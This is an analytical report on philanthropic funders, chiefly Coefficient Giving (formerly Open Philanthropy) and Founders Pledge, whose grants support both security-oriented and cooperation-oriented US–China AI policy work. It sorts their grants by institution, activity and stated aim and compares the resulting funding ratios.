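# Funders that back both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented AI policy work

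## What separates security-oriented from cooperation-oriented AI policy work?

Private donors pay for a good deal of the research and advocacy on how governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI). Some of that money supports work on national security, such as studies of how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI or keep China from getting advanced chips. Some supports work on cooperation, such as talks between American and Chinese experts, designs for international institutions, and verification, the technical and institutional methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement. Several donors fund both. The best known is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

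A funder has a mixed portfolio if its grants support both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work. Such a portfolio looks odd to anyone who believes that AI policy funders and groups divide into those who want to beat China and those who want to work with it (the hawk–cooperator contrast).

### Goals, outputs and audiences

Security-oriented work aims to protect or extend one country's or alliance's position in AI, while cooperation-oriented work aims to set shared rules or lower risk between rival states.

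| | Security-oriented work | Cooperation-oriented work |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep or widen a lead, deny a rival key inputs, prepare the armed forces | Prevent accidents and misreadings between rivals, agree on limits |
| Typical output | Proposals for export controls, studies of military AI, estimates of a rival's capabilities | Dialogues, joint statements, draft agreements, verification methods |
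| Intended audience | Officials and legislators of one country and its allies | Officials, scientists and companies in two or more rival countries |

Of these differences, audience is the least clear-cut. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, a brief from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, identifies one area of cooperation that outlasted the change of administration and four new ones. Its likely readers are in Washington, as are those of a paper on chip controls.

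*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "cooperation" to cover both coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately and in parallel, and collaboration, where they work on it jointly. One of its examples of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The exercise is cooperation in the ordinary sense, but it does not count as cooperation-oriented work, because the two countries are allies. A project to help allies pool their strength against China would be security-oriented.

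Cooperation with a rival doesn't require goodwill either. The same paper lists self-interested reasons for it: a risk may cross borders, a shared procedure may make the other side's behaviour easier to predict, or a project may cost more than one state can pay. A state that leads in a technology may even give it away. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, a reason that a hawk could have accepted.

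### Export controls, diplomatic tracks and types of grant

Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad. In AI policy they mainly cover advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and the main concern is sales to China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close a gap that had let Chinese companies train their models on American chips in other countries' data centres. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for US licences for the most advanced chips. The rule also restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A study that traces how chips reach Chinese users and proposes such a rule is typical security-oriented work.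 But the idea behind it has mixed origins. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay hostile to the policy, traces the idea of computing power as a strategic chokepoint to circles concerned with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Talks between states are classified into tracks by who takes part. The Institute for Regional Security's *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* describes Track 1 as official diplomacy, conducted by professional diplomats and ministers. The American and Chinese governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to begin what the American government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November.

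Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different states. A Princeton University study, which follows the work of Joseph Montville, says they are meant to help official leaders by exploring solutions without the demands of formal bargaining. One long-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its products include a bilateral glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts as part of the infrastructure of cooperation between the United States and China. Track 1.5 dialogues include both officials and non-officials. The Institute for Regional Security has run them for nearly two decades.

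In practice, the two kinds of work overlap. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, from Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, notes that participants in unofficial talks often brief their governments afterwards, and that Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. It treats this link to government as an advantage, because ideas that never reach officials change nothing. Its best historical case is the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs. When Soviet participants rejected human inspectors as a way to tell secret nuclear tests from earthquakes, the conferences proposed sealed seismic detectors instead. Negotiators did not adopt the detectors, but the proposal helped move deadlocked talks towards the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The document presents its cases as examples of how such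 talks can work and does not claim to prove that they generally do. Founders Pledge estimates that one session of dialogue usually costs $100,000 to $300,000.

Funders support this work mainly through project grants and general support. A project grant pays for a specific piece of work. Founders Pledge, for example, made or advised on a €115,000 grant for a US–China session on risks where AI meets biology. General support is money that a grantee may spend as it chooses. A think tank that receives $1 million in general support could hire a China analyst, renew its lease or start a programme that the donor has never heard of. The distinction matters when inferring a donor's intentions, because general support ties the donor only to an institution, not to a particular activity.

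### Why the contrast matters to donors

Many donors in this field care about AI policy because they fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe. For them, the two kinds of work are rival ways of gaining time. A pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, sets out both lines of reasoning. One group wants to slow development to give researchers more time to solve technical problems and society more time to adapt, and is cautiously optimistic about international cooperation. The other group believes that the United States is ahead and that keeping the lead will provide time for safety. On this view, a country could use part of a two-year lead for testing but would not dare to if its lead were only two months.

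Each approach can defeat its own purpose. Racing risks a security dilemma, in which one state acts to make itself safer, its rival cannot see the intention, assumes the worst and responds in kind, and both end up less secure even though neither meant to attack. Founders Pledge gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme. After President Nixon renounced such weapons, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a ploy, and the defector Ken Alibek recalled that they saw defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden offensive programme. They built the largest biological weapons programme in history. If export controls had the same effect on Beijing, they would speed up the Chinese AI programme they are meant to slow and leave both countries less time for safety work.

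If American developers stop to test their systems and Chinese developers do not, China takes the lead and the pause achieves nothing. Cooperation short of a pause also carries risks, which Bucknall and colleagues describe. Safety research can make systems more capable as well as safer, as training models on human ratings of their answers did. Joint projects can reveal sensitive information or let a rival's engineers plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment. Their paper rates these risks lower for verification research and common protocols than for shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

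Much of the dispute depends on how Chinese policy responds to American policy. Someone who believes that China will develop AI as fast as it can whatever the United States does sees little to lose from chip controls and little to gain from talks. Someone who believes that China is largely reacting to the United States draws the opposite conclusion. A donor who cannot tell which is right faces sign uncertainty, meaning they don't know whether achieving a goal, in this case tighter controls, would do more good than harm.

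Supporting security-oriented organisations can also make it harder for a Western funder to pay for policy work inside China later. Founders Pledge lists as one obstacle that such a funder may be suspected of running an influence operation.

### Three ways to sort a grant

The number of a donor's grants in each category depends on how the counter classifies them. Three reasonable tests are the institution that receives the money, the activity it pays for, and the aim the funder states. These tests often give the same answer, but not always.

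A hypothetical donor gives an American defence think tank $600,000 for three sessions of talks with Chinese AI experts, at $200,000 a session.

- **By institution**, the grant is security-oriented. The think tank works mainly for the Pentagon, and its other publications concern deterrence and weapons.
- **By activity**, it is cooperation-oriented. The money buys a Track II dialogue.
- **By stated aim**, everything hangs on a sentence in the funder's database. "To reduce the risk of an accidental clash" would make the grant cooperation-oriented. "To improve American understanding of Chinese AI programmes" would make it security-oriented, with the same people in the same hotel.

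Dialogues do yield intelligence, which makes that last reading less cynical than it may sound. According to Founders Pledge, a participant can learn from who attends, who defers to whom and which proposals make the other side uncomfortable, and organisers on both sides expect reports to go back to their capitals. One interviewee described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from Chinese state security. The invented grant also closely resembles a real project. Founders Pledge has supported a set of American, Chinese and Russian dialogues tied to work on space risks at RAND, the research institute with long-standing ties to the US military.

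All three tests have weaknesses. The institution is the easiest to look up but the crudest guide, since large think tanks employ people who disagree with one another. The activity is closest to what the money buys, but general support grants don't specify one, so they can't be classified this way. Funders usually state their aim in a line or two written for the public, and many entries give none beyond "to support" the grantee's work.

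The coding rule is therefore to record all three labels for each grant, leave a label blank where evidence is missing, and report any conflict between labels. In the invented case, a tally by institution would count the whole $600,000 as security-oriented, while a tally by activity would count it all as cooperation-oriented, so a critic and a defender of the donor could each cite the grant truthfully. Motives are recorded separately as stated if the funder has put them in writing, inferred if the evidence is the pattern of grants or other people's accounts, and unknown otherwise.

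### Three explanations for a mixed portfolio

Governments also mix the two approaches, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether they do so by design or because officials disagree. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule on a Monday, as President Trump was setting out for China. By that Friday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had helped draft the chip curbs, was telling an interviewer that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An economist in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributed the curbs to divisions within the administration. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends combining the two approaches in a "dual-track strategy",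 in which the United States pursues the lead in AI and works with Beijing on shared dangers.

The same difficulty arises with donors. Three explanations of their mixed portfolios are worth testing, and more than one may be true of the same funder. We would expect to see both kinds of grant under any of the three, so distinguishing between them depends on what else the records should contain if each were true.

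A **deliberate hedge** is a spread of grants chosen so that the result is acceptable however an uncertain question turns out. If a donor is hedging between racing and cooperating, there should be evidence that one decision-maker weighed the two together: a strategy document that admits uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms, a budget that divides money between the two, or a shift in the proportions when the outlook changes. A funder's use of the word "hedging" is weak evidence, since Founders Pledge mostly uses it to mean keeping unofficial talks going through a change of president, which is a hedge within cooperation-oriented work.

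A large funder may back both kinds of work because its staff and advisers, across several programmes, hold different views of China. If so, the two kinds of grant should cluster by programme, responsible officer or period, and the balance between them should shift when people join or leave. Colleagues' public statements should also conflict on substance. There may be no document explaining how the grants fit together, because nobody planned them as a whole.

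**The two kinds of work may conflict less than outside observers suppose.** A donor with one steady aim, such as lowering the risk of catastrophe, may find good projects in both. If so, the records should show similar stated aims on both sides, institutions that do both kinds of work, and individual projects that are hard to classify as one or the other. The three labels on a grant should also conflict often. If the labels nearly always match, and the security and cooperation grantees share no staff, projects, or conclusions, this explanation is doubtful.

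## What has Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded on each side?

Coefficient Giving's published grants from 2019 to 2025, all made under its old name, Open Philanthropy, include about $143 million to security institutions and $2.2 million to two organisations that work on international AI governance and dialogue. This ratio of 65 to 1 depends on sorting the grants by recipient, so it may not reflect a strong preference for the security side. Most of the money can't be assigned to either side by what it pays for, because the public records rarely name an activity.

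### The grants and their labels

All but one of the amounts below come from the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures' database largely repeats Open Philanthropy's wording. The amount for the grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, which reproduces the funder's entry.

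Five recipients count as security institutions: Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Safe AI Forum count as cooperation institutions. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), IAPS, the research organisation GovAI and two programmes at Oxford have no institutional label. A dash means that the funder's entry has too little evidence for a label.

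| Date | Recipient and purpose | Amount | Institution | Activity | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | CSET, launch | $55,000,000 | Security | – | Partly cooperation |
| Jan 2021 | CSET, general support | $8,000,000 | Security | – | – |
| Aug 2021 | CSET, general support | $38,920,000 | Security | – | – |
| Apr 2023 | RAND, fellowships and research | $5,500,000 | Security | – | – |
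| Oct 2023 | RAND, several initiatives | $10,500,000 | Security | – | – |
| Jul 2024 | RAND, fellowships and research | $2,500,000 | Security | – | – |
| After Jul 2024 | RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $6,000,000 | Security | – | – |
| May 2025 | RAND, several initiatives | $2,500,000 | Security | – | – |
| Undated | CNAS, planning grant | $24,350 | Security | – | – |
| Undated | CNAS, projects on AI and security | $116,744 | Security | – | – |
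| Sep 2021 | CNAS, working group on military AI | $101,187 | Security | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Jul 2022 | CNAS, AI policy and governance | $5,149,398 | Security | – | – |
| 2025 | CNAS, AI policy and governance | $8,324,325 | Security | – | – |
| By May 2021 | CSIS, planning grant on AI accidents | $118,307 | Security | – | – |
| Mar 2025 | IST, chip export control enforcement | $240,597 | Security | Security | Security |
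| Mar 2022 | Carnegie, international AI governance | $597,717 | Cooperation | Cooperation | – |
| Apr 2025 | Carnegie, international AI governance | $443,732 | Cooperation | Cooperation | – |
| Undated | Safe AI Forum, AI policy (two grants) | $1,167,513 | Cooperation | – | – |
| Undated | CISAC, planning grant on AI accidents | $67,000 | – | – | – |
| After Sep 2020 | CISAC, scenarios on strategic stability | $365,361 | – | – | – |
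| Undated | GovAI, general support | $2,500,000 | – | – | – |
| Undated | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, technical governance | $5,423,018 | – | – | – |
| Undated | Oxford's Blavatnik School, protecting AI from cyber theft | $264,666 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | IAPS, general support | $11,510,081 | – | – | – |

Only the export control grant counts as security-oriented on all three tests. No grant counts as cooperation-oriented on all three.

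### CSET and the worry about technological superiority

The largest grant, of $55 million, was to launch the think tank CSET and support it for five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's goals included assessing technology in countries of interest to American policymakers. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence community. Its founding team included William Hannas, who had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise; Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on arms control and strategic stability at the Pentagon; and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had studied Chinese AI from Beijing.

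CSET's staff and subject matter make it a security institution, but Open Philanthropy gave reasons for funding it that an advocate of cooperation could share. *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig, argues that national-security policymakers often focus too much on technological superiority, and Open Philanthropy agreed. Superiority does not prevent accidents or deal with what Danzig calls emergent effects, which appear only when many parts of a system interact. His example is the First World War, and Open Philanthropy added arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes. It thought that the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such dangers much worse, and that better-informed officials could reduce them.

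Open Philanthropy founded a national-security think tank, CSET, partly to correct what it saw as a common mistake in national-security circles. It stated that motive at the time of the grant. But lowering risk between rivals was only part of the aim, and the case for the grant did not rest on talks or agreements with China, hence the "partly" in the table. CSET's staff also reviewed the page before publication, so both organisations were content to make this account public. Open Philanthropy's 2020 essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* draws inspiration from the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

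Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might prompt AI regulation too early, and that advice on such a poorly understood technology might be premature.

Good Ventures records two further grants in 2021, one of $8 million for general support and another of $38.92 million over three years, listed as *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the launch grant, they total $101.92 million. CSET announced an increase of $42 million and a total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The totals agree, but the announced increase is about $3 million larger than the August grant.

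Both 2021 grants were general support, so they can't be classified by activity. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director at the time, praised the funding for letting researchers choose important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". The launch grant was almost as unrestricted, since it funded a whole institution.

### The gifts to RAND's president

In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left for the White House and then became president of RAND. Open Philanthropy kept supporting CSET and also began to support RAND, with five gifts worth $27 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

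- **April 2023, $5.5 million.** Matheny chose a technology policy training programme and a research fund to produce information for policymakers, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.
- **October 2023, $10.5 million.** Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the training programme and the research fund again, and adds the Pardee RAND Graduate School and a new research centre for China studies.
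- **July 2024, $2.5 million.** This went to the training programme and the research fund, as Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records.
- **After July 2024, $6 million.** Matheny gave all of it to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy.
- **May 2025, $2.5 million.** The four uses in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* match those of October 2023 word for word. The China centre is still "new" nineteen months later, so someone may simply have copied the old text.

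The China centre is weak evidence that the funder is hawkish, though it is the item most likely to interest anyone looking for a hawkish funder. The entries don't break down the gifts by use, so the centre may have received most of the money or very little. A China centre can also serve either aim, for example by estimating what Chinese laboratories can do or by explaining Chinese policy to Americans who are preparing for talks.

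Most importantly, Matheny made the choice. Open Philanthropy said it made the gifts because his earlier work had impressed it and RAND could use the money well. It made another discretionary gift after the centre appeared on the list, which suggests that it had no strong objection, but it is unknown whether it wanted such a centre.

In September 2025, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave RAND another $10 million for AI evaluation, which means testing what AI systems can do. The table includes only amounts from published grant entries, so it omits this gift, but the ratios below show what difference it would make.

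### Security institutions with other kinds of project

CNAS is a Washington think tank that specialises in defence and national security. Its two large grants are $5.1 million from Open Philanthropy in July 2022 and $8.3 million that Good Ventures records for 2025. Each covers three years of "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance", a description broad enough to include a paper on chip controls or a draft treaty.

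The smaller CNAS grants are a little more specific. One paid for planning possible projects on AI governance, and another for work by Paul Scharre on AI and security. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes the most informative one, a $101,187 grant that Longterm Wiki's *Grant* dates to September 2021. It supported an 18-month working group of technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to study confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps meant to prevent miscalculation and conflict between states.

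The grant's institution and activity labels conflict in the same way as those of the invented grant in the previous section. It amounts to less than 1% of the CNAS funding in the table.

Two planning grants show how poorly the institution test can work. Open Philanthropy gave $118,307 to CSIS, a Washington think tank, and $67,000 to CISAC at Stanford, both to explore projects on "AI accident risk in the context of technology competition". The test classifies the CSIS grant as security-oriented and leaves the CISAC grant unclassified, although the two grants have the same purpose.

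The grant to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is easier to classify. According to Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, it paid for research and workshops on why companies fail to comply with export controls and how several government agencies could enforce them together. In *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, IST gives the purpose as "safeguarding U.S. national competitiveness". Open Philanthropy's stated aim is better enforcement, and its entry does not mention competitiveness.

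### Carnegie and the Safe AI Forum

Carnegie, a foreign-policy think tank, received $597,717 over two years for a research project on international AI governance led by Matt Sheehan. In April 2025 it received $443,732 for two more years. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* dates the first grant to March 2022 and says the second funds research on the international governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems.

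Support for Carnegie fell from about $299,000 a year to about $222,000, while the main CNAS grant rose from about $1.7 million a year to $2.8 million. This is only slight evidence of a shift towards security, because the Carnegie renewal covers a single researcher's project and the CNAS renewal covers the think tank's work across AI policy.

Open Philanthropy gave the Safe AI Forum two grants totalling $1,167,513, described only as support for "its work on AI policy". That description would fit a domestic lobbying group equally well. I count the grants as cooperation because Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing risks from AI.

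### Grants that are hard to place

Another $20.1 million went to work that the institution test cannot classify as security-oriented or cooperation-oriented. That is nine times the amount in the cooperation column, so the comparison between the two sides depends heavily on how one counts it.

The $11.5 million for IAPS is more than half of the total. Open Philanthropy's description of the think tank mentions AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance, which means governing AI through control over computing power. The work could therefore include both chip controls and international agreements, and because the money is general support, IAPS decides how to divide it. GovAI's $2.5 million is also general support.

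At Oxford, the Martin AI Governance Initiative received £4.25 million over four years for a programme of students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. Open Philanthropy says they will do technical analysis that can support AI governance, which could help one government or several. The Blavatnik School project on cyber theft is also hard to assign to one side, because protecting AI systems from thieves helps the leading country but also keeps dangerous systems away from criminals, a goal rival states may share.

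The larger CISAC grant paid for the study of hypothetical scenarios about AI and strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Studying strategic stability fits the definition of cooperation-oriented work fairly well, but the Pentagon studies it too.

### How the ratio changes

Coefficient Giving has given $143.0 million to institutions on the security side: $101.92 million to CSET, $27.00 million to RAND, $13.72 million to CNAS, $0.24 million to IST and $0.12 million to CSIS. It has given $2.2 million to institutions on the cooperation side: $1.04 million to Carnegie and $1.17 million to the Safe AI Forum.

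Re-sorting the same grants by activity can give different results, depending on how much one assumes about vague entries.

| Way of sorting | Security | Cooperation | Security to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By institution | $143.0M | $2.2M | 65 to 1 |
| By activity, assuming that vague grants pay for the recipient's usual work | $142.8M | $2.9M | 50 to 1 |
| By activity, without general support and other vague grants | $55.4M | $1.7M | 33 to 1 |
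| By activity, only where the entry clearly names one | $0.24M | $1.14M | 1 to 4.7 |

The 50-to-1 figure comes from moving the CNAS working group and the CSIS planning grant into the cooperation column and adding both CISAC grants. The 33-to-1 figure comes from making those changes and also removing the RAND gifts, CSET's general support, the two large CNAS grants, the CNAS planning grant and the Safe AI Forum, whose entry is as vague as the others. Nearly all the remaining security money is CSET's launch grant, which counts as security funding because one of CSET's goals was to assess foreign technology.

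The ratio reverses if one also excludes that launch grant, Scharre's projects and the studies of accidents and stability. That leaves one security grant, for export control enforcement, and three cooperation grants, for the CNAS working group and Carnegie's two projects. These four grants make up less than 1% of the money in the table, far too little to show that Open Philanthropy preferred cooperation.

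Including the $10 million for AI evaluation at RAND would raise the institutional ratio to 69 to 1. When grants are sorted by activity, this one belongs in neither column, because a government can use such tests to keep a lead or to set limits with a rival. The hard-to-place grants could change the institutional ratio much more. It would fall to about 6 to 1 if they all counted as cooperation and rise to 74 to 1 if they all counted as security.

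Open Philanthropy probably spent far more on the security side, though the records are not enough to determine how much more. CSET and CNAS focus on security, so most of their general funding is unlikely to have gone to dialogue.

The totals don't show current priorities, because CSET accounts for 71% of the security total and received all its money by August 2021. Grants to security institutions dated 2022 or later come to $40.7 million. If the undated Safe AI Forum grants also belong to that period, the ratio of security to cooperation funding since 2022 is about 18 to 1.

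Cost also explains some of the gap. CSET used its money to build a staff of more than 50 and had published over 120 reports by the time it announced its larger grant. Dialogue is cheaper. At the price Founders Pledge gives per session, $2.2 million would buy 7 to 22 sessions. But a permanent institute for dialogue or verification would also cost tens of millions, and the table contains no grant to found one.

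### The 2026 call for proposals and recent giving

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, lists six subjects: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of frontier companies, international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis. The international heading covers multilateral governance and efforts to improve "coordination and cooperation among key state actors".

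No heading is specifically about keeping an American lead or competition with China. Security-oriented work could still qualify under several headings, since the technical one includes compute governance and protecting AI models from theft. Applicants under every heading had to show that their work could help reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which gives some support to the idea that both kinds of grant share one aim. But the headings only list subjects the funder was willing to consider, so they don't show how it divided the money.

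The call was also better suited to projects than to single events. Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and suggested that other funders would ideally take on smaller projects. A single dialogue session would often cost less than $200,000. Carnegie's 2025 grant, which came through a request for proposals on AI governance, was just above that amount.

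After closing the call, Coefficient Giving had its staff spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. It expects to hold more calls on AI governance but has not decided when. In July 2026 it also divided the field between two teams, one for US AI policy and one for AI governance and international policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Future grants to Washington think tanks may therefore come from a different team than grants for international work.

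Coefficient Giving's overall AI funding has grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. "Security" has a broader meaning there than in the table, and the figures don't show how the funding is split between hawks and cooperators.

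The 2026 AI grants that the post singles out support neither security-oriented nor cooperation-oriented policy work. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, received $160 million, and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, received a three-year renewal of $68 million. Another $10 million is for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

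Both kinds of policy work together make up a small share of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, puts those grants at $409 million for 2025. The 2025 grants in the table total $23 million, or about 6% of that, but the true share is probably higher because the table is incomplete.

### What the public records omit

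Manifund found that, as of 1 November 2026, the public database did not contain the grants to Resolution, Redwood or the mathematics institute. Those three grants are worth more than $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants for 2026 then listed under Coefficient Giving's main AI fund combined. A large new grant for military AI research or for talks with China could also be missing.

Coefficient Giving also makes unpublished grants. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says in a footnote that its author does not know the total of these grants.

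The amounts in the database also change. An older copy of Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists the 2022 grant at $4,816,710, and the current entry, updated in April 2024, lists it at $5,149,398. The $332,688 increase is more than three times the cost of the working group with Russian and Chinese experts, but it appears only as a note that the amount was updated.

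Other donors' money is even harder to trace. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. The call for proposals mentions more than 20 other philanthropists who might fund an application. If one of them follows Coefficient Giving's advice and funds a dialogue, Good Ventures has no grant to record. Moskovitz also gives through other channels, including $29 million for the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has its own evaluators.

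These gaps may hide more cooperation work than security work. Founders Pledge notes that work inside China risks being suspected of being an influence operation, which gives donors and Chinese participants a reason to avoid publicity. A grant to a Washington think tank carries less of that risk. This is an inference from the incentives, and no figure supports it.

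## Which other funders back both?

Four other grantmakers fund both security-oriented and cooperation-oriented work: the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. None of them leans as heavily towards security institutions as Coefficient Giving does. Founders Pledge spends more than half its money on dialogues, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the two sides amounts of the same order of magnitude. Carnegie and Longview are less clear examples, because much of the work that makes their portfolios mixed concerns nuclear weapons or quantum technology and involves AI only marginally.

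### The Founders Pledge fund

Founders Pledge publishes what it pays for talks with Chinese experts, though donors have reasons to keep quiet about them. Its *2025 Impact Report* describes the fund's strategy as "defusing great power competition", on the premise that every potential catastrophe calls for international cooperation. In 2025 the fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects. Six of the grants, totalling about $930,000, paid for dialogues. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* calls the organisation one of the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy on such risks, which suggests that the field is very small, given that the fund spends under $1 million a year on it.

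Three of the ten grants mainly concern nuclear weapons. The largest, $400,000, pays Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to study how states could end a nuclear war. A $250,000 grant funds new talks, organised by Pacific Forum, among American, Russian and Chinese experts. Inter Mediate, whose staff include former diplomats and senior UN officials, received $40,000 for backchannels between pairs of rival countries.

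Two more grants fit neither side: $100,000 for AI journalism at the Tarbell Center, and $150,000 to the Institute for Progress to improve the US government's technical decisions on AI and biosecurity. The table lists the other five, with the same three labels used for Coefficient Giving. It also includes an undated grant described in Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response*. A dash again means there is too little evidence for a label.

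| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Institution | Activity | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INHR, US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI and biosecurity | $200,000 | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy, AI in its training for negotiators | $100,000 | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| IST, plans for US–China talks on advanced AI | $140,000 | Security | Cooperation | Cooperation |
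| Brookings and the Hoover Institution, briefings based on US–China talks | $50,000 | – | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| CNAS, talks among the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | $250,000 | Security | – | – |
| CNAS, detecting and responding to AI threats | $156,770 | Security | – | – |

The first two grants count as cooperation-oriented on all three tests, unlike any of the listed Coefficient Giving grants. The split among the five grants from 2025 still depends on the test. By institution, $390,000 went to security and $300,000 to cooperation. By activity, $490,000 went to cooperation and none clearly to security.

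The CNAS dialogue is the hardest to classify. It is a Track II dialogue, but no rival takes part, so it isn't cooperation-oriented. The agenda covers biological risks, cyber threats, safety standards and export controls. Founders Pledge argues that no AI governance regime can work without Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control much of the world's chip fabrication and chip-making equipment. But if the participants agree on a common position on what to sell to China, the grant will have helped one side of the great-power competition that the fund wants to defuse. In its account of the grant, Founders Pledge doesn't discuss the possibility that the talks could tighten the chip controls at the centre of that competition.

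The IST grant is more straightforward. It pays for planning possible US–China dialogues on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), superintelligence and related threats. Founders Pledge wants talks that would "resonate with the current U.S. administration". It doesn't say why it chose IST, but a security institute can probably get a hearing from officials who would ignore a peace group. The stated reason for the Hoover grant is similar. Hoover joined Brookings in roundtables and briefings for administration officials so that a larger and more varied group of policymakers would hear the results of the US–China talks.

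Founders Pledge also cites access as a reason for the separate CNAS grant, pointing to the think tank's record of reaching senior officials and to former staff who now hold senior national-security posts. The project has little to do with China. It is about how the US government could notice and contain an AI system that acts against human interests, and it covers whistleblower protection, a safety review board and crisis plans adapted to AI. Because the threat comes from AI itself, the grant is neither security-oriented nor cooperation-oriented. Founders Pledge says it earlier funded CNAS to work on an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement", which would be cooperation-oriented, but gives no amount.

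Earlier grants follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Founders Pledge made or advised on grants of $100,000 for US–China talks run by Carnegie China, $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue on AI and $200,000 for Pacific Forum's talks on nuclear risks. Two much larger grants, $2.4 million to the Carnegie Endowment and $3 million for the RAND project on space, included US–China–Russia talks as one component, but the share that paid for talks is unknown. Together, these two grants exceed the $3.57 million that the fund had granted in total by the end of 2025, so much of the money must have come from donors whom Founders Pledge advised.

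Reuters reported that Chinese delegates to the Pacific Forum talks gave assurances that their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge warns against taking such claims at face value.

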